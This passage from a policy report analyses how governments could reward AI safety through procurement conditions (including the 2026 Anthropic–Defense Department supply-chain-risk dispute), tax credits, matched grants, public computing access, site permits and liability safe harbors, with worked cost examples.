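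The European Union has model contract clauses, updated in 2025, for public bodies that buy AI. A buyer can use them to write duties such as risk management and human oversight into the contract. Their use is voluntary, and they too work as conditions, so a supplier that exceeds them gets nothing extra.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments make audits of frontier developers part of their purchasing processes, with especially strong requirements for health and defense. They also want government contracts to require developers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. An audit requirement fits the conditions for spreading fairly well, because it would apply to the whole company, most of its cost would be fixed, and private customers could use the published result. FedRAMP's record suggests that the government would also have to help pay for smaller suppliers' audits, or exempt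 them, if it wanted them to keep bidding.

In January 2026, by contrast, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Defense Department to include an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts the provision gives up the right to forbid lawful uses that it considers unsafe, so the requirement excludes developers that insist on such limits.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

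Anthropic would not accept the provision in full. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. U.S. defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had given the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, the terms of use barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. When the department asked that fall to use Claude for all lawful purposes, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

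On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the department would label it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced the label and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic.

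The department said that the military, not a supplier, decides how to use its tools within the law. Before the deadline, Common Dreams quoted its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying the limits could jeopardize critical operations and put troops at risk. Under Secretary Emil Michael argued in an internal memo that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behavior during a military operation. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. A military buyer could reasonably reject such an arrangement, since a commander may not have time to wait for a company's answer.

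Anthropic's chief executive publicly gave the company's side in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that today's AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that AI can assemble scattered, legally purchased data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law has not caught up. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and may choose other contractors, and offered to help it move to one. He called the two threats contradictory because one implied that Anthropic was a security risk and the other implied that Claude was essential to national security.

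Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the department had based it on two laws. On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims. By then the department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Anthropic had also given uncontradicted evidence that it could not alter or shut down a model once the department was running it. The judge found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She noted that the day after Hegseth signed the label, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and that agencies were soon discussing how to use Anthropic's newer Mythos model. The ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

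Thayer (2026), an outside critic, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The second court, a federal appeals court in Washington, gave that concern more weight and upheld the label under the other law on September 25 by two votes to one. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defense work. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the label "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can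 Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as still open in November. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment if they refuse Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) says the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed similar rulings in favor of the executive branch three times since 2018.

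Whichever side wins, the government can use purchasing to penalize a safety measure as easily as to reward one. Anthropic had passed the government's security checks, including the highest FedRAMP level for a version of Claude, and those approvals did not protect it. A developer deciding whether to spend $100 million on safety to win future contracts now has to consider whether the next official will want the same things. That uncertainty lowers the value of any promised preference. Writing the preference into law, with published criteria and a right of appeal, would restore some of that value.

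### How much government business is worth to a frontier developer

The contract at the center of the dispute was small for Anthropic. It was worth at most $100 million a year ($200 million over two years), or about 0.7% of the $14 billion in annualized revenue the company reported in February 2026. The department gave OpenAI, Google and xAI agreements with the same ceiling. That is at most 0.5% of revenue for OpenAI, which reported more than $20 billion in annualized revenue for 2025, and far less for Google. At a 20% margin, the whole agreement would bring in $40 million of profit. That would not close the $70 million gap, even if a safety program raised the chance of winning the agreement from zero to certainty.

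Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times what the agreement could bring in over a year. Most of the threat came from Hegseth's order that defense contractors stop dealing with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. More than one hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic gave the estimate in a lawsuit, where it had reason to stress the damage. The California court blocked the measures within a month.

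A government could use the same channel to reward safety by requiring its contractors to buy AI only from audited developers. Far more revenue would then depend on the audit than any single agency could offer, and the requirement would reach developers that do not sell to the government directly. It would also impose costs on thousands of companies that had no part in the decision. After February's order, the contractors' trade associations described such costs to the California court, including terminated contracts and products that their members had to re-engineer. Giving long notice and limiting the rule to AI that contractors use for government work would avoid much of that disruption, but less revenue would then depend on the audit.

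## Tax credits and matched funding for safety research

A tax credit for safety research is open to any developer that does the research and owes tax, while a government contract helps only developers that want government business. The credit also cuts the cost of the research by a known amount.

### How a credit lowers the price

A tax credit lets a developer subtract a percentage of its qualifying research spending for the year from its tax bill. With a 20% credit, the $100 million safety program in the earlier example costs the developer $80 million. The program returns only $30 million to the developer, so the loss falls from $70 million to $50 million, and a developer that cares only about profit still doesn't run it. The credit would have to be 70% for the developer to break even.

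In general, a credit at rate *t* makes a project worthwhile when

*b* ≥ (1 − *t*)*c*

A 20% credit cuts the developer's cost to 80 cents per dollar spent, so it changes the decision only for projects that return between 80 cents and a dollar, which the developer was already close to funding. Work that protects the public but earns the developer very little, such as keeping a model from helping with biological weapons, needs a far higher rate.

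A matching grant adds a fixed amount of government money to each dollar the developer spends. A one-for-one match would pay half the cost of the program and leave the developer $20 million short. A match and a credit that cover the same share of the cost have the same effect on the developer's decision. But a government can more easily afford to cover a large share through grants, because officials choose the projects and cap the budget.

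| Support for the $100 million program | Government pays | Developer's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% credit | $20 million | $50 million |
| 25% credit | $25 million | $45 million |
| One-for-one match | $50 million | $20 million |
| $7 for every $3 from the developer | $70 million | None |

### Paying only for the increase

Suppose a developer spends $80 million a year on safety research and would spend $100 million with a 20% tax credit. A credit on all spending would cost the government $20 million and produce $20 million of new research. An incremental credit, which applies only to spending above a base amount (here $80 million), would produce the same increase for $4 million, because each additional dollar of research would still cost the developer 80 cents. Britain's research relief has covered all qualifying spending, while the main US research credit is incremental.

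The base for a 20% credit on additional research spending is hard to choose. If it is last year's spending, an extra dollar of research earns the developer 20 cents now but raises next year's base by a dollar, which cuts next year's credit by 20 cents. The developer gains only the use of 20 cents for a year, worth about 2 cents at 10% interest. A fixed base avoids this but soon goes out of date in a fast-growing industry.

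*AI Security Tax Incentive*, a two-page memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25% tax credit, with the previous year's spending as the baseline. Developers could leave security-sensitive details out of the required publications, but would also have to maintain a public policy on how they manage risk as their models improve. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the credit, which would expire after ten years. The group pressed Republicans to include it in the 2025 budget package, as Axios reported in *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025), but the law Congress passed in July 2025 did not contain it.

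The baseline does little to encourage developers to increase their spending. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's explanation of the plan, gives the example of a developer with $40 million in qualifying investments and applies the 25% to the full amount. On that reading, the baseline determines only whether a developer gets the credit, not how large it is. A developer that spent $80 million last year would get nothing for spending $80 million again, but $20 million for spending one dollar more. It could collect about $20 million a year for the life of the credit by raising its budget a dollar each year. Applying the credit only to the increase, or requiring a minimum rate of growth, would fix this weakness.

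Haykel also describes the resulting $10 million as tax-exempt income for the developer. At the 21% federal corporate rate, that exemption would save the developer $2.1 million, or about 5% of what it spent, whereas a true credit would save it the full $10 million. For developers that operate at a loss and owe no tax, Haykel suggests making the credit refundable or letting them sell it.

### Credits for buyers and repayment after failures

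Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that AI developers spend tens to hundreds of times as much on capability as on safety. They want to use the tax code to make safety research profitable without making other AI research unprofitable, an approach they think is more realistic in the United States than new restrictions. Their plan combines a credit for safety research, incentives for customers who buy safer products, and a rule that takes tax benefits back from unsafe developers to pay for public safety projects.

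The qualifying costs in a 2025 draft reviewed by the tax scholar Doron Narotzki included staff training, work on making systems behave as intended, tests against deliberate attacks, and research into how models reach their answers. The draft proposed starting with broad categories that tax officials could verify and refining them as the field matured. It argued that waiting for perfect measures would favor spending on capability in the meantime.

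The buyers' credit would go to people and companies that use certified AI systems. It is modeled on tax breaks for efficient appliances, which led Korean and Japanese manufacturers to redesign products for the American market. The credit could influence foreign AI developers similarly. Arbel gives 10% as a possible rate. On $14 billion of annual sales, roughly Anthropic's level in February 2026, a 10% credit could cost up to $1.4 billion a year, twenty times the incentive gap in the example. A 0.5% credit would close that gap if the developer could raise its prices by the same amount. The credit's cost grows with sales, but the cost of making a model safe may not, so a rate that suits a small developer could heavily overpay a large one.

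Recapture has the opposite problem. Suppose a developer has received $20 million a year for five years and must repay all $100 million after a catastrophe. If carelessness raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, as in the earlier example, the threat of repayment adds only $900,000 a year to the expected cost of carelessness. Recapture could do much more to deter common failures. If carelessness raised the yearly chance of a serious data leak from 5% to 50%, the same threat would add $45 million a year. The 2025 draft *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* went further and proposed escalating tax penalties for developers that did not comply with safety standards.

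Someone also has to confirm that the claimed work was safety research. Arbel says *Tax Levers* addresses this with audit rules and attestations, which are formal statements that a claim is true. The paper's proposal would require detailed safety documents, compare claims with industry benchmarks, and build on the IRS's experience checking ordinary research claims. But IRS auditors mostly decide whether work counts as research at all. Deciding whether AI research counts as safety research is a new task, and Narotzki notes that tax officials may need outside experts or extensive retraining.

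### Relabeling ordinary work as safety research

Safety and capability research overlap, so telling them apart will sometimes be hard even for experts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, came partly out of safety research and also made chatbots far more useful. A developer could honestly claim much of its work on such methods as safety research. The eight fields in the Americans for Responsible Innovation memo include "human-AI collaboration", which could cover much ordinary product design. The Centre for Future Generations' *We have no science of safe AI* warns that developers already present gains in capability as progress on safety.

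China's InnoCom program shows how companies respond when they can report ordinary expenses as research. From 2008 it cut the corporate tax rate from 25% to 15% for qualifying high-tech companies whose research spending reached 3%, 4% or 6% of sales, depending on their size. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used manufacturers' tax records and found large clusters of companies just above each threshold. By comparing these clusters with a smooth curve fitted to companies farther from the thresholds, the paper estimated that the program raised reported research spending in 2011 by 25% among large companies in the affected range, 17% among medium ones and 10% among small ones.

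Part of that increase was other spending relabeled as research. Other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the thresholds, which suggests that companies had reported some of those costs as research. Chen and colleagues use a model of companies' choices to estimate that 24.2% of reported research spending was relabeled. The share was highest at companies that found it hardest to expand real research.

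This weakens Arbel's argument that elaborate schemes to exploit a modest credit would make no economic sense. Chinese companies didn't need an elaborate scheme, since they could simply file an expense under another heading. (The tax cut was large, though, and Chen and colleagues find that larger tax cuts lead to more relabeling.)

Relabeling weakens incremental credits the most. If the developer in the example raises its real safety budget from $80 million to $85 million and relabels another $15 million, it reports $100 million and collects $4 million. The government then pays 80 cents per dollar of new research instead of 20. Chen and colleagues simulated replacing InnoCom with an American-style credit. Per unit of new research, the credit cost far less than InnoCom if companies didn't relabel, but about 65% more if they relabeled as much as they had under InnoCom. The two cost the same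 when relabeling under the credit fell to about 14% of reported research.

InnoCom limited relabeling because officials audited only the companies that applied for it, while a general credit spreads auditors across every claimant. A safety credit for frontier developers would have perhaps a dozen claimants, so the government could have people who understand the research examine each one closely. That seems a better solution to the overlap problem than relying on companies' concern for their reputations. The list of qualifying research should also favor work with little commercial value, because relabeling is harder there and developers have the least reason to fund it on their own.

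### Whether rich developers would respond

Arbel argues that the purpose of a tax credit is to change how a developer divides its budget, because the credit gives a research director a reason to assign the next team or cluster of chips to safety. This is a reply to the objection that a company spending billions of dollars on chips doesn't need public money to hire safety researchers.

The strongest evidence that research incentives work comes from smaller companies. In August 2008 Britain raised the asset limit for its more generous research relief from €43 million to €86 million. Companies that qualified could deduct an extra 75% of their research costs from taxable profit, compared with 30% for larger companies, and could take cash if they had no profit. *Do tax incentives increase firm innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2020) compared companies just below the new limit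 with those just above it. It used assets from 2007, before companies had much reason to adjust them, so the two groups should have been alike in other respects.

Companies below the limit more than doubled their research spending, and their patents rose by about 60%. The increase in patents suggests that much of the extra research was real, since relabeling other expenses as research doesn't produce inventions. The researchers estimate that the whole relief program generated about $2 of private research for each $1 of public money from 2006 to 2011. The version published in 2023, *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?*, reports that the effects lasted up to seven years and attributes their size to companies that had trouble raising money.

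Frontier developers will probably respond less strongly. Earlier studies usually found that a 1% fall in the price of research raises spending by 1% to 2%. At those rates, a 20% credit would raise an $80 million safety budget to $100 million to $125 million. A credit on all spending would cost $20 million to $25 million, so each public dollar would buy $1 to $1.80 of additional research. That is still a reasonable return if the research is useful.

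It may be lower in AI, because tax accounts leave out part of the cost. If $40 million of the $100 million program's cost comes from delaying sales and using chips that could have earned more elsewhere, the developer can claim only the other $60 million, and a 20% credit pays $12 million.

### The Orphan Drug Act

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's main precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewards companies for developing drugs for rare diseases. A drug qualifies if it treats a disease that affects fewer than 200,000 Americans, or if the company can show that it does not expect to recover its costs. According to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, the Act originally offered a tax credit for half the cost of clinical trials, exemptions from fees, and seven years of exclusive rights to sell the drug for that disease. The credit is now 25%, according to *How Adopting the Orphan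 Drug Credit Benefits Qualifying Life Science Companies*, by the accounting firm Withum. Regulators have approved hundreds of orphan drugs since the Act passed, and Arbel points out that large drug companies responded to the incentives even though they were already rich.

It is harder to say how many of those drugs would have existed anyway. Genetics and biotechnology advanced quickly over the same period, and the credit came with a monopoly that may have been worth more to the companies. The economist Wesley Yin addressed part of this problem in 2008 by tracking new clinical trials before and after the Act. He found a lasting increase for the more common of the rare diseases and a much more limited effect for the rarest. He later found that part of the response came from drugs for narrow subgroups of common diseases. Some of those treatments were useful, but they also let companies obtain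 a rare-disease reward for a larger market.

Yin's first result matches the condition for a credit to work. With a 50% credit, a company that expects to recover 60% of its costs from patients will go ahead, and one that expects to recover 20% won't. AI safety research that makes a product more reliable resembles the first case, while research that protects against catastrophe resembles the second. AI safety research also lacks the monopoly that helped make orphan drugs profitable.

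### Published findings and rivals

A requirement to publish increases the developer's shortfall. If $10 million of its $30 million private benefit came from a safety technique that rivals lacked, publication would widen the gap from $70 million to $80 million, and a 25% credit would leave it $55 million short. Developers might respond by publishing only their least valuable results, or by citing security reasons to redact commercially valuable ones.

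But the benefit to rivals is one of the main reasons to subsidize research. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that the British tax relief also increased innovation at companies working on similar technology. In AI safety, the public gains more when a careless rival adopts a good technique than when the inventor keeps it to itself. A government could pay a higher rate for published work to compensate the developer for what it gives up. Arbel also suggests patents with compulsory licenses at modest royalties, which would pay the inventor without letting it block anyone. Royalties would suit a distinct technique better than a general insight, and to collect them, the inventor would have to prove that a rival had used the technique in its secret training process.

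### Subsidizing the developer or its customers

The frontier developer may also be the wrong company to subsidize. Tsoy shows when this is the case, using a model of one AI provider and several competing customers. The provider decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each customer over the access fee. Customers can add their own safety training before they compete for consumers. Because the provider has already paid for its training when bargaining starts, it recovers only part of the value it created.

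In the version of the model with subscription fees, let φ be the provider's share of bargaining power, and let ρ, between 0 and 1, measure how well its general safety training carries over to customers' particular tasks. When customers also do some training themselves, the provider invests φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the level that would maximize the industry's total profit. With equal bargaining power and ρ = 0.5, it invests a quarter of that level.

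A subsidy to the provider would increase its investment, but total safety might not change, because each customer in the model aims for a certain level of safety and cuts back its own training when the provider does more. The subsidy then mainly saves the customers money, while a subsidy to the customers makes the final products safer. Once the provider does so much that customers do nothing themselves, only the subsidy to the provider helps. That becomes more likely as the number of customers grows, because the provider's work benefits all of them. Tsoy suggests that the government could recover part of the cost by taxing the companies involved.

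These results apply to frequent, smaller errors that more training data steadily reduces, not to catastrophes. A customer such as a travel agency is unlikely to spend anything on preventing biological attacks, so subsidizing the developer's work on prevention would not displace any effort by customers. For the same reason, the developer could not expect customers to pay much for that work, so the subsidy would have to cover nearly the whole cost.

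### Public grants and matched funds

When companies would gain almost nothing from the research themselves, the government is effectively buying it, and a grant does that more directly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes the standard case for public grants in AI safety, which is that exploratory research has large upfront costs and benefits that spread to everyone, so companies probably do too little of it. Grants also suit open-ended work whose results are hard to score.

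The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to study how to keep AI systems acting as people intend. The project started in July 2025 with £15 million from the institute and partners including Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, and it offered grants of up to £1 million. By February 2026 OpenAI had pledged £5.6 million, the total had reached about £27 million, and the first awards had gone to 60 projects. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency separately committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a program that seeks mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do.

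The Alignment Project, at roughly $36 million, is just over a third the size of the $100 million program in the example. It shows that developers will contribute to a common fund alongside a government, although OpenAI and Anthropic might have given similar sums to outside researchers anyway.

Under a formal match, the government would add at least one dollar for every dollar that a developer paid into an independent fund, and a panel with no ties to the developers would choose the projects. The developer could not relabel its own product work as a contribution, because the money would leave the company. The government would still have to compare each contribution with the developer's earlier donations to avoid matching gifts that the developer already planned to make. Grant officials can also favor well-connected applicants, a risk that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues give as one reason many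 countries prefer tax relief.

Money alone does not give outside researchers the same access to models and computing power as a developer's safety team. The developer's team can study its newest model before release, on the same chips that trained it, while a university team with a £1 million grant usually has to work with older or smaller models and whatever computing power it can rent.

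## Access to public computing power and sites

Governments can also support safety research with computing time, which is a practical reward because chips are scarce and access is easy to withhold. The owner of a supercomputer can close an account at any time, and the machine automatically records usage in GPU-hours (one hour on one graphics processing unit, the type of chip that trains most AI models). OpenAI acknowledges that independent researchers often struggle to do alignment research that requires frontier models and a lot of computing power, so public computing time should matter most to them.

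### Checking what the time was used for

Slides from a workshop at STFC (2024), a British research council, list metering, reporting and access controls among the systems at Isambard, a public computing center in Bristol. Metering records who ran a job and how long it took, but not whether the job made a model safer or just more capable. Someone who understands the research still has to compare the jobs with the proposal. A government could release computing time in stages, checking the results of each before releasing the next.

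Substitution is harder to catch. Suppose a company already uses 10 million GPU-hours a year on safety research, and the government gives it 2 million more. The company can move 2 million hours of its existing safety work to the public machine and use the freed chips to train its next product. Every public hour goes to safety research, as the company promised, but the company's safety research still totals 10 million hours. To prevent this, the government would have to monitor the company's own chips as well. A university lab with hardly any chips has little to substitute, so it is much easier to supervise.

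UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's public research funder, scored applicants to its 2026 call for proposals, *AIRR compute opportunity*, partly on whether their research depended on getting more computing power. Applicants reviewed one another's proposals, and UKRI planned to hold a partial lottery among those that scored well enough. It could then measure how much difference the computing power made by comparing what lottery winners and losers of similar quality went on to produce.

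### Programs in Britain, the United States and California

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) opened in July 2025. According to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its main machine, Isambard-AI, has about 5,448 Nvidia chips, and a smaller one in Cambridge, Dawn, has about 1,024 Intel chips. The program's page, *AI Research Resource*, now lists a newer Cambridge machine, Zenith, instead of Dawn. The government plans to invest up to £2 billion in public computing and expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030. Universities and companies can both apply. *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* lists up to 10,000 GPU-hours for newcomers and 20,000 for small firms developing a product, while UKRI's 2026 call, which closed in July, offered up to 1.4 million.

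Safety was one of the original reasons for building Isambard-AI. The University of Bristol's *Isambard AI Project Description*, part of the grant terms, says the machine should support research on reducing risks from frontier AI, "particularly AI safety." The AI Security Institute reports priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing. But the calls for outside researchers have mostly favored other subjects. *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) asked for work on fundamental AI, biosciences, materials, and defense and national security, and the 2026 call listed fields such as fusion energy and medical research. A safety team could probably have applied under a broad heading, but it would have earned no extra credit for working on safety. Sovereign AI, a government unit that backs British start-ups, does list "trust & assurance" as a focus area for AIRR access.

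The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024, pools computing time from federal agencies and private companies. *The NAIRR Pilot*, an analysis from Georgetown University's CSET, estimated its initial capacity at the equivalent of about 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips. According to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, universities, nonprofits and government agencies can apply, as can start-ups and small businesses with federal grants. The pilot gave safety more weight at first, when its initial call emphasized safe, secure and trustworthy AI. "AI interpretability, security and trust" is now one of four goals, alongside faster discovery, a larger workforce and wider use of computing resources.

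NAIRR has reached many researchers on a modest budget. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that it served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a center to run it. The award covers coordination, a national portal and user support, but not a large new supercomputer. The House of Representatives has passed a spending bill with another $30 million for NAIRR, according to *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* (MacKenzie). In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for the CREATE AI Act, which would write NAIRR into law. The House version would rely on donations from agencies and industry instead of new federal appropriations, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR*.

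California's CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, has no computers yet. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, calls for a plan for the cluster, but that section takes effect only once the legislature funds it, according to the text on CounselStack. The project dropped out of the state budget in a May 2026 review, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026). An independent group then organized the planning consortium with the state agency's approval and expects to report by January 1, 2027. Questions still to be settled include who can use the cluster.

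The agency's November 2026 report proposes a clearer safety role for CalCompute. It recommends letting independent researchers use the cluster to test advanced AI systems and safety measures, funded by a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to independent verification organizations. Developers would then pay for some of the outside scrutiny they receive, but verification would become more expensive, and some developers might skip it if it is voluntary.

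### Why public chips are too few for frontier developers

xAI's first Colossus data center, in Memphis, opened in 2024 with about 100,000 H100 chips, and the largest private sites have grown a great deal since. The table compares some public allocations with a center of that size, assuming that every chip runs around the clock. The last row values a GPU-hour at $2 and shows how much time would cover the $70 million incentive gap in the earlier example.

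| Computing time | GPU-hours | Chips running for a year | Time needed on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRR limit for a small firm's product | 20,000 | 2 | 12 minutes |
| Voltage Park's donation to NAIRR | 1 million | 114 | 10 hours |
| Largest grant in UKRI's 2026 call | 1.4 million | 160 | 14 hours |
| Enough to cover the $70 million gap | 35 million | 4,000 | 15 days |
| All of Isambard-AI for a year | 48 million | 5,448 | 20 days |

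Access to 160 chips for a year might lead a university lab to reorganize its research, but it would matter little to a frontier developer. Closing the developer's incentive gap would take almost three quarters of Britain's largest public AI machine. Developers would also hesitate to put an unreleased model on a computer they don't control. In the United States, they have donated to the public program, and the NSF listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the pilot's partners at its launch.

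Public computing power is therefore a promising reward for academics and small firms, especially if a program reserves a fixed share for safety. To influence frontier developers, a government would have to make computing power cheaper on a far larger scale, which could increase the risk from AI.

### When cheaper computing power increases risk

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, by McKay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, models developers racing to build a powerful and possibly dangerous AI system. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between safety (*X*) and performance (*Y*). Its performance *P* and safety *S* are

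*P* = *BY*^β

*S* = *AX*^α ÷ *P*^θ

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how quickly results improve with more computing power. The last parameter, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as the system gets more powerful. *S* is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so *S* = 9 means nine to one, or a 90% chance.

A developer's chance of winning the race, *w*, is its share of total performance. Winning is worth 1 if no disaster happens, and a disaster costs the developer *d*. If σ is the chance that nobody causes a disaster and *r* is the price of computing power, the developer chooses *X* and *Y* to maximize

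σ*w* − (1 − σ)*d* − *r*(*X* + *Y*)

If computing power gets cheaper and two identical developers each double both kinds of spending, *S* changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5 and θ = 0.5, the extra safety work more than offsets the added danger, and each developer's chance of avoiding a disaster rises from 90% to 91.5%. The chance that neither causes one rises from 81% to about 84%. With θ = 1.5, the extra performance adds more danger than the extra safety work removes, and the joint chance falls to 78%. In practice, developers would also change how they split their computing power. When Jensen and colleagues computed each developer's best response to the other, they still found that cheaper computing power reduces risk only when α is greater than θβ.

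Nobody has measured θ for catastrophic risks. The paper cites evidence that training language models to be helpful and to be harmless scales similarly with model size. That is mildly encouraging, but avoiding harmful answers may be much easier than controlling a system more capable than its developers.

In the model, a very large discount for only one developer makes a disaster almost impossible, because rivals can no longer compete and the favored developer can concentrate on safety. This result assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. If a developer with no competitors still gains from higher performance, even a huge discount may not make it safe. A government would also have to be willing to create something close to a monopoly.

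A smaller discount may reduce risk more if it goes to the developer that cares less about safety. That developer then has less need to cut corners, and the more careful one won't sacrifice as much safety to catch up. If the careful developer gets the discount instead, its rival may cut corners to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to make up for the added risk.

Which effect is larger depends partly on what the developers disagree about. In one version, they disagree about how hard safety is, and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If the rival thinks safety is trivially easy, the discount should go to the careful developer, probably because the rival already spends so little on safety that it can cut little more. If the disagreement is moderate, giving the discount to the careful developer can be worse than giving it to the rival. The case for favoring the careful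 developer also becomes unreliable if every competitor can cause a disaster, since a reckless rival is then dangerous even when it loses.

In another version, the developers agree on how hard safety is, but one expects to lose more from a disaster. Under many of the assumptions tested in the paper, the discount then does more good if it goes to the less worried developer. A government would therefore need to know how cautious a developer is and why, and companies have a strong incentive to misrepresent both.

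These results are theoretical, and the researchers checked them by computer for a range of parameter values rather than proving them in general. In the model, computing power is the only input, developers know one another's beliefs, and they all make a single choice at the same time. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's summary of the work, concludes that changing prices alone doesn't look especially promising and that a discount for developers that pass a safety audit is "probably much better." Such a discount rewards safety work directly, so the government has less need to guess how developers will spend the savings, but it works only if careless developers usually fail the audit.

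### Land, power and permits

Frontier developers have much more reason to want help with land, electricity and permits, because lacking any of them can delay a data center even when the developer has the money to build it. If a new data center would earn its owner $1 billion a year in profit, opening it one month earlier is worth about $83 million, more than enough to close the $70 million gap. Faster permits cost the treasury little, but nearby residents lose some protection if officials review a project less carefully, and other electricity customers may pay more.

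The US government briefly attached safety conditions to access to federal sites. On January 14, 2025, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to make federal sites available for large AI data centers. Companies that leased them would have had to meet security standards, evaluate the national security implications of the models they developed there, and bring in enough clean power to match their use. President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025. The Energy Department announced its first four sites the next day, so the conditions never applied to developers there.

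Trump's replacement order speeds up permits and opens federal land to data centers, but it dropped the requirement to evaluate models. A project can qualify by committing at least $500 million in investment or by adding more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand. Developers qualify on the same terms however careful they are, so the order gives them no reason to do more safety work. The administration's AI Action Plan, released the same day, recommended one security condition, which was to keep foreign adversaries' technology out of the infrastructure that supports AI.

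Britain has AI Growth Zones, where the government helps data centers get planning permission and electricity. The *UK Compute Roadmap* presents them mainly as a way to attract investment and revive local economies.

Access to public computing power and sites lowers computing costs for every developer that uses it. In the model, lower costs make a disaster more likely if the difficulty of making systems safe rises fast enough as performance improves. Making access conditional on an audit would give developers a reason to spend some of the savings on safety.

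The government has the most leverage to set conditions before construction starts. Once a developer has spent billions of dollars on a site, officials will be reluctant to evict it over a failed audit. A lease could instead release electricity in stages, for example 200 megawatts at opening and another 200 after each satisfactory audit. The terms can't be too demanding, since a developer can often build on private land and generate its own power. They also have to cover the whole company, not only the models trained on the site, because a developer with several data centers could train its riskiest model at one of the others.

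## Protection from lawsuits in exchange for meeting safety standards

A government can also reward an audited developer by protecting it from lawsuits. This costs the treasury almost nothing because the cost falls on people injured by the developer's systems, who recover less in damages. The protection is valuable only if the developer would otherwise have to pay damages, which depends on existing law.

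In the United States, most claims over AI harms would have to rest on negligence, which makes a company pay if its failure to take reasonable care caused the injury. The law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts apply this test narrowly. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. A developer that ran all the standard tests would therefore probably not be liable if a criminal got around its safeguards, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American courts already apply that rule to blasting with dynamite and keeping tigers.

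A safe harbor protects a firm from some of this liability if the firm meets stated conditions. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $7 billion in damage, and would lose the resulting lawsuit. Its expected liability is $70 million a year, so full immunity would be worth the same as the incentive gap in the earlier example. The table shows what weaker protection would be worth to the same developer, using made-up figures for how well each kind works.

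| Protection | What happens in court | Assumed strength | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | The court dismisses the claim | Complete | $70 million |
| Affirmative defense | The developer wins if it proves that it met the conditions | Works in 80% of cases | $56 million |
| Damages cap | The victim can win, but only up to a limit | $2 billion limit | $50 million |
| Presumption of reasonable care | The court assumes the developer was careful unless the victim shows otherwise | Halves the victim's chance of winning | $35 million |

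### How much the shield adds, and what it costs

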